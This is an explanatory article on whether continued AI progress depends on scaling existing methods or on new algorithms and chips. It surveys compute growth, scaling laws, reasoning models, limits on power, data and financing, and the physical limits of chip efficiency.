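# Whether further AI progress needs new hardware or new algorithms, and how uncertain the timing of such breakthroughs is

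## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved over the past decade mainly because developers applied more and more computing power to a small family of methods. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. Some expect larger computers and gradual improvements to existing methods to produce machines that match people at most mental work. Others think someone must first invent a different learning algorithm, a different kind of chip, or both. Nobody can put a date on a future invention, so forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on which side is right and on what each side means by "needed".

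### The inputs and the basic terms

Progress in AI depends on money, chips, data and algorithms. Money buys chips, and chips supply compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Data is what a system learns from, such as text, images or computer code. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working system, and better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, though in practice the term also covers gains from better data.

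*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates how fast these inputs grow. The amount of compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Together they account for a roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. Algorithmic progress adds a factor of about three. Multiplying 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. This is the yearly growth factor for effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years.

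The figure is rough. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of six for the algorithmic factor, which would double the product. The calculation leaves out data, so it holds only if developers can find enough of it. It also treats algorithms as separate from compute, which may be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that most of the past efficiency gains they could account for depend on training at large scale. If so, a developer who stopped buying more compute would also lose part of the algorithmic factor.

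Scaling means improving a system by giving an existing method more compute, data and parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to compute, data and parameter count. It is usually a power law, in which each doubling of an input cuts the error by about the same fraction.

Nearly all large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's parameters to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, they train the model further for particular tasks and for good behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and is rewarded for what works. Then they freeze the parameters. Running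 the finished model is called inference. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers, so it uses more compute at inference.

According to Genewein and colleagues, post-training has recently begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or even more. "More compute" can therefore mean a larger pretraining run, longer reinforcement learning, or more thinking time per answer.

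### Three meanings of "needed"

A breakthrough here means a new method or device that performs better than refined versions of existing ones could at an affordable cost. People who say that AI needs a breakthrough may mean that the present trend will stop without one. They may mean that the trend can continue without one but will never reach a specific goal, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that matches people on most cognitive tasks. Or they may mean only that a breakthrough would bring the goal sooner.

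*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, calls the first two claims "continuation" and "sufficiency". It treats them as a single disagreement because both concern the distance between present systems and AGI. It is better to keep them separate, because each can be true without the other. A model's prediction error could keep falling for another ten years while the model still lacked some ability that AGI requires. The trend could also end a year after a system had reached AGI, in which case reaching it would not have required a new idea.

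Different evidence also bears on continuation and sufficiency. A flattening curve would be evidence against continuation. Sarma and colleagues note that both camps expect further gains on familiar tests, so those gains would settle little about sufficiency. To assess it, they would look at whether models trained with much more compute can handle tasks unlike anything in their training data.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a method that cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of ten saves about a year. It saves less if the forecast already includes a yearly factor for algorithms, because that factor assumes such methods will be found. A discovery can therefore be large by the standards of the field and still move the forecast date only slightly.

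The difference between "impossible without a breakthrough" and "slower without a breakthrough" is often one of budget. Genewein and colleagues discuss an extreme case, a mathematical ideal called AIXI, which is an agent that performs best on average across all tasks a computer could in principle pose. No computer can run AIXI itself, but programmers can write approximations that provably improve with more compute. Brute-force versions would require explosive growth in compute for each modest gain. In theory, then, enough computing power might be sufficient without further ideas, but the electricity would be too expensive for this to be practical, so the definition of a breakthrough has to mention affordable cost.

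The answer also depends on the goal. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its model Astra and said that AGI may have arrived or be imminent. Two weeks later, in the *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser asked researchers what the term means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. By his definition, the transformer and pretraining were enough to reach AGI, and no further breakthrough is needed.

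Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. They report a fairly broad consensus that present training methods fall short of it, and expect the missing parts, such as the ability to go on learning after release, to come as additions to those methods. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness holds that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person and would have read far less. Scaling can hardly meet that bar, because it means making models larger and training them on more data. Bach's definition of the goal includes a requirement about method, so the need for a new method follows almost automatically. People assessing the same model in the same month can therefore reach three different answers, depending on how they define the goal.

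### How new a new idea has to be

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, responds to the claim that AGI needs a new paradigm in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He says the key question is how much of a new paradigm it needs. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish three degrees of change: a refinement improves an existing part, a new component adds a part but keeps the main method, and a paradigm shift replaces the main method.

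Gundlach and colleagues give an example of each and a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. If an old training method uses compute C and a new one reaches the same performance with C/f, the gain is f, so a new method that needs half the compute has a gain of two.

- Refinements include better ways of normalising the signals inside a network, or a better procedure for adjusting its parameters. In experiments on small transformers, most such changes brought a gain of less than two each.
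- Mixture-of-experts is a new component. It divides part of the network into many sub-networks and activates only a few of them for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it themselves; from earlier studies they take a gain of about two.
- The move from the LSTM to the transformer was a paradigm shift, at least within language modelling. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy error target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, the gain comes to about 77.

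An advance's grade does not follow from the size of its gain, since a good refinement and a new component can each bring a twofold gain. The transformer stands out in these figures because its advantage grows with scale, so a trial on a small computer would have greatly underestimated it.

Whether a change counts as a paradigm shift also depends on how far back one looks. Alexander pictures the field as an evolutionary tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) around 2010 and the transformer in 2017. The LSTM and the transformer are different species on that tree, but both belong to deep learning. Someone who expects AGI to need "a new paradigm" might mean a successor to the transformer or, in a much bigger change, a replacement for deep learning.

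Alexander also argues that new paradigms have mostly allowed scaling to continue after an older method stopped improving with scale, and that laboratories have little reason to gamble on a new paradigm before then. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect paradigm shifts to come in response to a ceiling. The transformer fits this account only loosely. It replaced the LSTM, which kept improving with more compute in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, though more slowly than the transformer.

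Hardware advances also range from refinements to shifts. The yearly gain in compute per dollar comes mostly from refinements. Analog computing would be a shift, as would neuromorphic chips, which imitate the electrical spikes of nerve cells. Genewein and colleagues mention both, but only as speculation.

### Why reasoning models are hard to classify

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024. It far outscored GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on common tests of mathematics and science, though OpenAI probably used less than 20 percent more compute to train it. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's scores. They fitted a curve relating compute to test results for OpenAI's models, then used it to find the compute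 that corresponds to o1's score. On a set of PhD-level science questions, this was about nine times as much as GPT-4o had used. Their central estimate across several tests and models was about ten times, with a range from one to a hundred. Using versions of Anthropic's Claude that can switch extended thinking on and off, they attributed roughly half of the gain to the new training and half to longer thinking at inference.

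Ho and Berg call this a major algorithmic innovation, plausibly bigger than the transformer on the tests they used. That comparison is weak because Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer differently, by its prediction error, and their extrapolated figure of 77 is well above ten. The gain from reasoning was also uneven. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks.

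Other people describe the same development as scaling. Sarma and colleagues list step-by-step reasoning among the aids that believers in scaling already take for granted. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used both descriptions in a January 2025 essay quoted in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. He called reinforcement learning of this kind a "powerful new paradigm that is early on the scaling curve" and wrote that companies were quickly raising their spending on it towards hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

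OpenAI kept the transformer and pretraining for o1, but added a stage of training and had the model run longer at inference. That makes o1 a new component in design, though its gains in mathematics resemble a paradigm shift. Someone who said in 2023 that larger pretraining runs would not be enough can claim o1 as vindication, and so can someone who said that more compute would keep improving ability, because what developers were scaling had changed since then. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on scaling post-training on a smaller model. The claim that "scaling is enough" remains too vague to test until someone specifies what developers are to scale.

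### The main positions

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three archetypes. Their report describes the debate but adds no new evidence about who is right. RAND discloses that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting, while human researchers gave directions, checked facts and revised. The researchers found wrong and invented citations in the drafts and corrected them.

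Scaling maximalists expect existing architectures, more compute and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. They allow for better algorithms, but consider them minor compared with the effect of added compute. RAND's example of a maximalist is Amodei, who has also spoken of a new paradigm, which suggests that the label only roughly describes the people it is applied to.

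Paradigm shift advocates hold that deep learning is a sound foundation but cannot reach AGI by scaling alone. Their views vary widely. At one end, people accept that the trend will continue, want only targeted additions, and expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Of the three grades, many of them are asking for a new component. At the other end, people expect deep learning to hit fundamental limits, and they place AGI in the 2050s or later.

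Economic skeptics, unlike both groups, doubt that AGI-level systems would change the economy quickly, given regulation, the cost of reorganising firms, and the time it takes to build robots and factories. Their views on when such systems will exist vary, and some expect them soon. Sarma and colleagues point to the electrification of American manufacturing, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. A late date from an economic skeptic is no evidence that AI needs a new algorithm or a new chip, and averaging it with the engineer's date mixes forecasts of two different events.

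## How far more compute, data and money can carry existing methods

People who expect larger computers to keep producing better models rely on scaling laws. The best-known early one comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), for which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers of many sizes. Prediction error fell roughly as compute to the power −0.05, as long as the models had enough parameters and text.

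### What a scaling law implies

If error scales as compute to the power −0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. If compute grows fourfold a year, that takes ten years.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had used about as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and text in equal proportion as compute grows, so a hundredfold increase in compute should go into ten times the parameters and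 ten times the text.

Their formula also includes a minimum error, because some of what people write is unpredictable however good the model is. Only the error above that minimum can shrink, and it falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15. Ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of this reducible error, and halving it takes about ninety times the compute. Total error must therefore level off eventually, even if the reducible part keeps falling at the same rate.

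A small fall in error can still mean a large gain in ability. The error is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Ability depends more on the hard ones, such as the number at the end of a long calculation, so the average may barely change when a model starts getting them right. Long tasks magnify the effect. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing 34 steps in a row, and at 99 percent it has an even chance of finishing 69.

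METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures something close to this. Its time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) plots the horizon of OpenAI's models against the compute OpenAI used for research and training. The two grew at nearly the same rate, so each tenfold rise in compute came with roughly a tenfold rise in the horizon. That gain is far larger than 11 percent, though better algorithms also contributed to it.

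### What limits each input

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. On that trend, the largest run of 2030 would use about 2×10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4, which itself used ten thousand times as much as GPT-2. For each constraint, Epoch estimated what a single developer could obtain by 2030 and how large a run it would allow. It counted chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI chip, and power in gigawatts (GW).

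| Constraint | Available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Time (steps that must follow one another) | two to nine months of training | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

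They expected power to be the first constraint and chips the second, and judged a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP likely to be feasible. At first, training runs kept to the trend of fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in its published summary, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4, and fourfold yearly growth would give the same increase over that period. AI companies rarely disclose such figures, so it is hard to say how closely later models have followed the trend.

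**Money.** The 2024 study left open whether anyone would pay. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines, projects that if the trend continues, the leading machine of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold.

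Companies growing this fast have to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows a $50 billion building plan that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have lent nearly the whole sum. The largest loan, $34.5 billion, is for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the loan if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but this case is weaker evidence about later years, because most of the lenders were relying on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's, and Broadcom can guarantee only a limited amount of debt.

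Revenue has supported the lenders' optimism. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. They note that if this revenue kept tripling every year, a naive extrapolation would have it match the size of the world economy in about six years. So either growth will slow within that time or AI will have transformed the economy.

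Investment growth becomes unsustainable sooner. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. At the past decade's growth rate of 2.5 times a year, it would pass $15 trillion in three years, about half the annual output of the United States. The largest cloud companies' total capital spending is already growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this spending quadrupled in the three years or so after GPT-4, which works out at about 1.6 times a year. Unless AI itself causes an economic boom, a shortage of money will probably start to slow the trend before 2030.

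Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million AI chips had been shipped by the end of 2025. The computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations.

The world's AI compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, well below the fourfold growth of the largest training runs. Leading developers can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from a quarter to the whole in about three years. These companies would therefore have to slow to the pace of chip production by around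 2028, or somewhat earlier if Google and Meta keep their own chips. Manufacturers could speed up, but with spending already near $1 trillion a year, this would require what Epoch AI calls "dramatic economic changes".

**Electric power.** The 2024 researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. They expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so a run 5,000 times larger would need about 200 times the power, or some 6 GW. All American data centres together consumed around 20 GW at the time.

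Builders have kept up so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more work per watt. At the ten-month pace, a 1.1 GW site, such as the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, would grow to 9 GW in about two and a half years. In a little over seven years it would need as much electricity as the United States produced in 2023, so the pace has to slow well before then.

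The more immediate difficulty is lead time. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that developers could rapidly expand gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to, and that the power infrastructure would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips. A company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power, if it orders early enough. But companies that need the power in 2029 have to commit the money now, before they know what the models of 2027 can do.

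**Text.** The same study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030. Under the Chinchilla rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP needs around 800 trillion tokens, roughly the entire web before any poor-quality text is removed. Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times and by adding images, video and sound. On these figures, they would reach the limit around 2030. This limit is the least certain of all, because the largest run in the table's data row is over 3,000 times the size of the smallest. The supply also varies by subject, since the web contains a great deal of computer code but very few transcripts of confidential negotiations.

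In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name data and energy as bottlenecks that could slow or stall progress before 2030. They also report that more compute in initial training continues to improve models. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage of data fairly smoothly by training models on records of the models' own attempts at tasks, in simulations and in the real world. Such training is mostly reinforcement learning, so developers would be making up for scarce text by using more compute for reinforcement learning.

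### The price of more reinforcement learning

Developers turned to reinforcement learning as growth in pretraining slowed. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the increase in pretraining compute from GPT-1 to GPT-4 at a factor of a million. GPT-4.5 used ten times more than GPT-4, and OpenAI soon retired it. Reinforcement learning initially used very little compute, so developers could multiply that amount many times at little cost.

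The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued in October 2025 that this cheap phase was nearly over. He began with two OpenAI charts of o1's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Using 100 times more compute to think about each problem raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The reinforcement learning slope is half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more training. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

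Ord then related this to the jumps between GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier estimates equate such a jump with about 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so matching the jump would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

Scaling up reinforcement learning becomes more expensive as its share of the training cost grows. When it cost 1 percent as much as pretraining, using ten times more of it raised the total bill by less than a tenth. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive, and each further tenfold increase makes it nearly ten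 times as expensive again. Grok 4 trained on 200,000 chips. To gain another jump the size of one between GPT generations this way, xAI would need a million times as many chips and five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. After that, developers would depend on letting models think longer, which adds to the cost of every answer.

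Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind Ord's argument are limited, that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3, and that the cost of any given level of ability falls fast. The first objection is strong. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and Ord's best evidence covers one company's scores in one competition. His factor of a million also depends heavily on the slope. If reinforcement learning needed one and a half times as many factors of ten as inference, instead of twice as many, the factor would be about 30,000. That would still be expensive, so the objections cast more doubt on the size of the factor than on the direction of the argument.

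His expectation about inference has held up less well. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models use more compute per task partly because they now take on larger tasks. On the hardest tasks they can complete half the time, frontier models cost roughly 3 percent of what a person would cost. Redwood Research finds that this share has not risen as models improved, as it should have if longer thinking were the only way left to make progress. Because half the attempts fail, the cost per finished task is at least double, and someone has to check the results, but even 10 percent of a person's wage would not stop a company from using the model.

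Total demand may outgrow computing capacity even if each task is cheap. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year and demand for their output about tenfold. Nvidia's latest chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of the requests, while demand was between 200 million and 4 billion. At those growth rates, even a fivefold surplus would vanish in a year and a half. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain. If they are about right, developers will have to choose between using their chips to serve customers and using them to train the next model.

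### If compute grows more slowly

Genewein and colleagues use yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. At their unrounded product of 11.25, effective compute grows a thousandfold in 2.9 years. If investment stays at its present level, the product drops to 4.5 and the same gain takes 4.6 years.

The calculation assumes that the remaining factors stay constant whatever developers spend. But researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues built this dependence into a small model. The time horizon is some function of A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, E, and more slowly as good ideas become harder to find:

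growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E

λ measures how strongly research responds to extra compute, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The equation describes the long run, but with inputs growing this fast, the system reaches its long-run behavior within months. If experiments and training each take a constant share of total compute, both A and C grow in proportion to that total. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this means that their growth rates are proportional, so if compute's growth rate halves, the horizon's does too.

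In the example above, flat investment cuts compute growth from 3.75 times a year to 1.5 times, about 31 percent of the former rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, it falls from a factor of 3 a year to about 1.4. A thousandfold gain in effective compute then takes 9.3 years, twice as long as when algorithms improve independently. The effect of a halt in investment growth therefore depends as much on what drives algorithmic progress as on the investment itself.

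Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. If the past trend simply continued, models would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2029. The slowdown delays this to 2033, and it delays 80 percent reliability on month-long tasks by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown.

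These dates depend on two assumptions. One is that only compute limits research on algorithms. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research themselves and progress speeds up without more hardware. The other is that the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth stays at its 2019 to 2025 level. Redwood Research now describes frontier horizons as doubling every few months. If compute has not sped up to match, the ratio has already changed and the forecast underestimates how fast horizons will grow. The spending projections are also a year old, and You and Bye's revenue figures make a later slowdown more plausible than it was then.

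Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if investment stayed flat, better hardware and more efficient software would cut the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This again assumes steady algorithmic progress, but even if the cost only halved each year, it would fall to about $1 million in ten years.

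A developer who runs short of money, chips or power trains smaller models than planned, but those models still perform about as well as the scaling law predicts for their compute. If the method itself had a ceiling, models would fall short of the law even with ample inputs. A shortage of one input can look like such a ceiling when the other inputs keep growing. Whitfill and colleagues found an example when they tested whether the horizon rises in a straight line with training compute, on logarithmic scales, within two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The line flattened at the top. Meta had trained its models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same body of text, so the largest had the least text per parameter. When the researchers corrected for this imbalance with the Chinchilla formula, a single slope accounted for 95 percent of the variation within the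 families, up from 91 percent. Some of the flattening therefore probably came from too little text for the size of the model, which more data would have fixed.

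## What better chips contribute, and whether new kinds are needed

A developer's compute is the number of chips it can buy multiplied by the work each chip does. According to *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), by Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of ten million between 2012 and 2024. Over the same years, the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip rose 5,000-fold, roughly doubling every year. Developers got the remaining factor of 2,000 by running more chips in parallel. If chips stopped improving, a developer would have to increase its number of chips almost fourfold every year, instead of roughly doubling it, to keep compute growing at the same rate.

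### Where the factor of 5,000 came from

In a Singapore lecture, Dally (2026), *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, broke the gain down into five parts, which multiply to about 4,800.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Room for more |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 | Two halvings before a single bit |
| Instructions that multiply whole matrices | 12.5 | Almost none |
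| Better transistors | 3 | Some, with diminishing returns |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | Uncertain |
| Two pieces of silicon sold as one chip | 2 | Yes, by paying for more silicon |

Chips have gained most from using shorter numbers. A chip multiplies much as people do long multiplication, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so the energy needed grows with the square of the number of digits. Halving the length from 32 bits to 16 cuts the energy per multiplication to a quarter.

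Four bits can represent only 16 values, so engineers have to place them carefully. Most of a network's parameters lie close to zero and a few lie far out. Nvidia's 4-bit format clips the outliers, places more of its values where most of the parameters are, and gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale. Clipping the outliers alone makes four bits almost as accurate as six. Dally expects future chips to go well below four bits, but says this will be harder than the step from 32 bits to 16. The energy of multiplication scales with the square of the number of bits, so going from four bits to one would cut it by at most a factor of 16, and would cut the amount of data to move by only a factor of four.

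The second-largest gain, which came from doing more arithmetic per instruction, is nearly exhausted. Before a chip can calculate, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. On the chips of 2012, this overhead took about 20 times as much energy as the single multiplication and addition that followed. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that performs 128 operations on small matrices at once, which cut the overhead to 22 percent of the energy used for the arithmetic. It is now about 11 percent, so removing it would save only about a tenth of the total energy for these steps.

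Better transistors contributed surprisingly little. The names of the manufacturing generations went from 28 nanometres to 4, a factor of seven, but work per watt rose only threefold. The names no longer match real dimensions, and the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

Sparsity means leaving out the many parameters in a trained network that are close enough to zero not to be needed. Zeros in random positions disrupt the regular patterns that chips handle well, and Dally spent four or five years on schemes that failed. Nvidia then settled on a rule that at least two of every four parameters must be zero. This doubles the speed, but only for networks that developers have retrained to fit the rule.

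The last factor of two comes from the B200, Nvidia's 2024 chip, which joins two pieces of silicon, each as large as the printing equipment allows. Because this gain comes from using twice as much silicon, it adds little to performance per dollar.

NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the breakdown, ends with the H100, the chip before the B200, and gives a total gain of 1,000 times. Comparing the two lists shows that the B200's further fivefold gain came from 4-bit numbers (a factor of 2), the second piece of silicon (2) and better transistors (about 1.2).

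The headline figure also compares 32-bit arithmetic in 2012 with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024. Dally puts the gain in work per joule at 1,250-fold. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) cites a doubling time of 2.7 years for chips doing 32-bit arithmetic, which is only a 22-fold gain over 12 years. Compute per dollar would rise about 130-fold in 12 years at the 1.5-fold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues report.

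Chips have continued to become more efficient at the same numerical precision. Slides for an ACM meeting list a peak of 3.1 trillion 8-bit operations per joule for Nvidia's 2020 chip, the A100. Dally's speed and power figures for the 2022 H100 work out to about 5.7 trillion.

In 2024 Dally expected another factor of ten from better number formats, sparsity and data movement, but he didn't say when. At the past pace of efficiency gains, that would take about four years. The Next Platform reports that an Nvidia test chip reached nearly 100 trillion operations per joule, against about 10 trillion for the H100's generation. Part of that lead came from 4-bit arithmetic, which the B200 has since adopted. The test chip reached its highest efficiency at a very low voltage.

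### How far physics lets efficiency go

Nearly all processors are CMOS chips (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), which build digital circuits from pairs of silicon transistors. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that the erasure of one bit must release:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which omits the factor ln 2, but their ranges are far too wide for the difference to matter.

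Random heat motion would keep flipping a transistor that switched at this energy, so reliable switching probably needs 10 to 100 times as much. Ho and colleagues assume between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, then estimate how many switches a calculation takes. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch during any one operation. That gives a minimum of 30 switches, and control circuits could raise the number to 3,000. A 4-bit operation would therefore use between 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules in the transistors alone.

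The wires between transistors probably use more energy than the transistors themselves. Whenever a signal changes, the chip charges or discharges a wire, which takes energy proportional to the wire's capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007. Shorter wires would save energy, but a lower voltage would save more. Going from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would cut the energy by a factor of 36. But at very low voltages, a transistor's on and off states are barely distinguishable. At the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, it would pass only about four times as much current when on as when off.

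Ho and colleagues drew values at random from all these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16-bit arithmetic, this is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation below or above gives a factor of 40 or 1,000. If efficiency at fixed precision keeps doubling every 2.7 years, counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the lower figure in the mid-2030s and the central estimate in the early 2040s.

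This limit also sets a minimum price for compute. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. If such chips became free but no more energy-efficient, compute would be 11 times cheaper, and it couldn't get any cheaper unless electricity did. If the price of compute fell by a factor of 1.5 each year, it would reach that minimum in about six years.

### Memory and the links between chips

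Moving a number usually takes more energy than calculating with it. In the figures Dally uses, which are for an older manufacturing process, reading a number from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching it from elsewhere on the chip takes about 50, of which 45 are used to carry the address there and the data back. Fetching it from a separate memory chip takes roughly ten times that.

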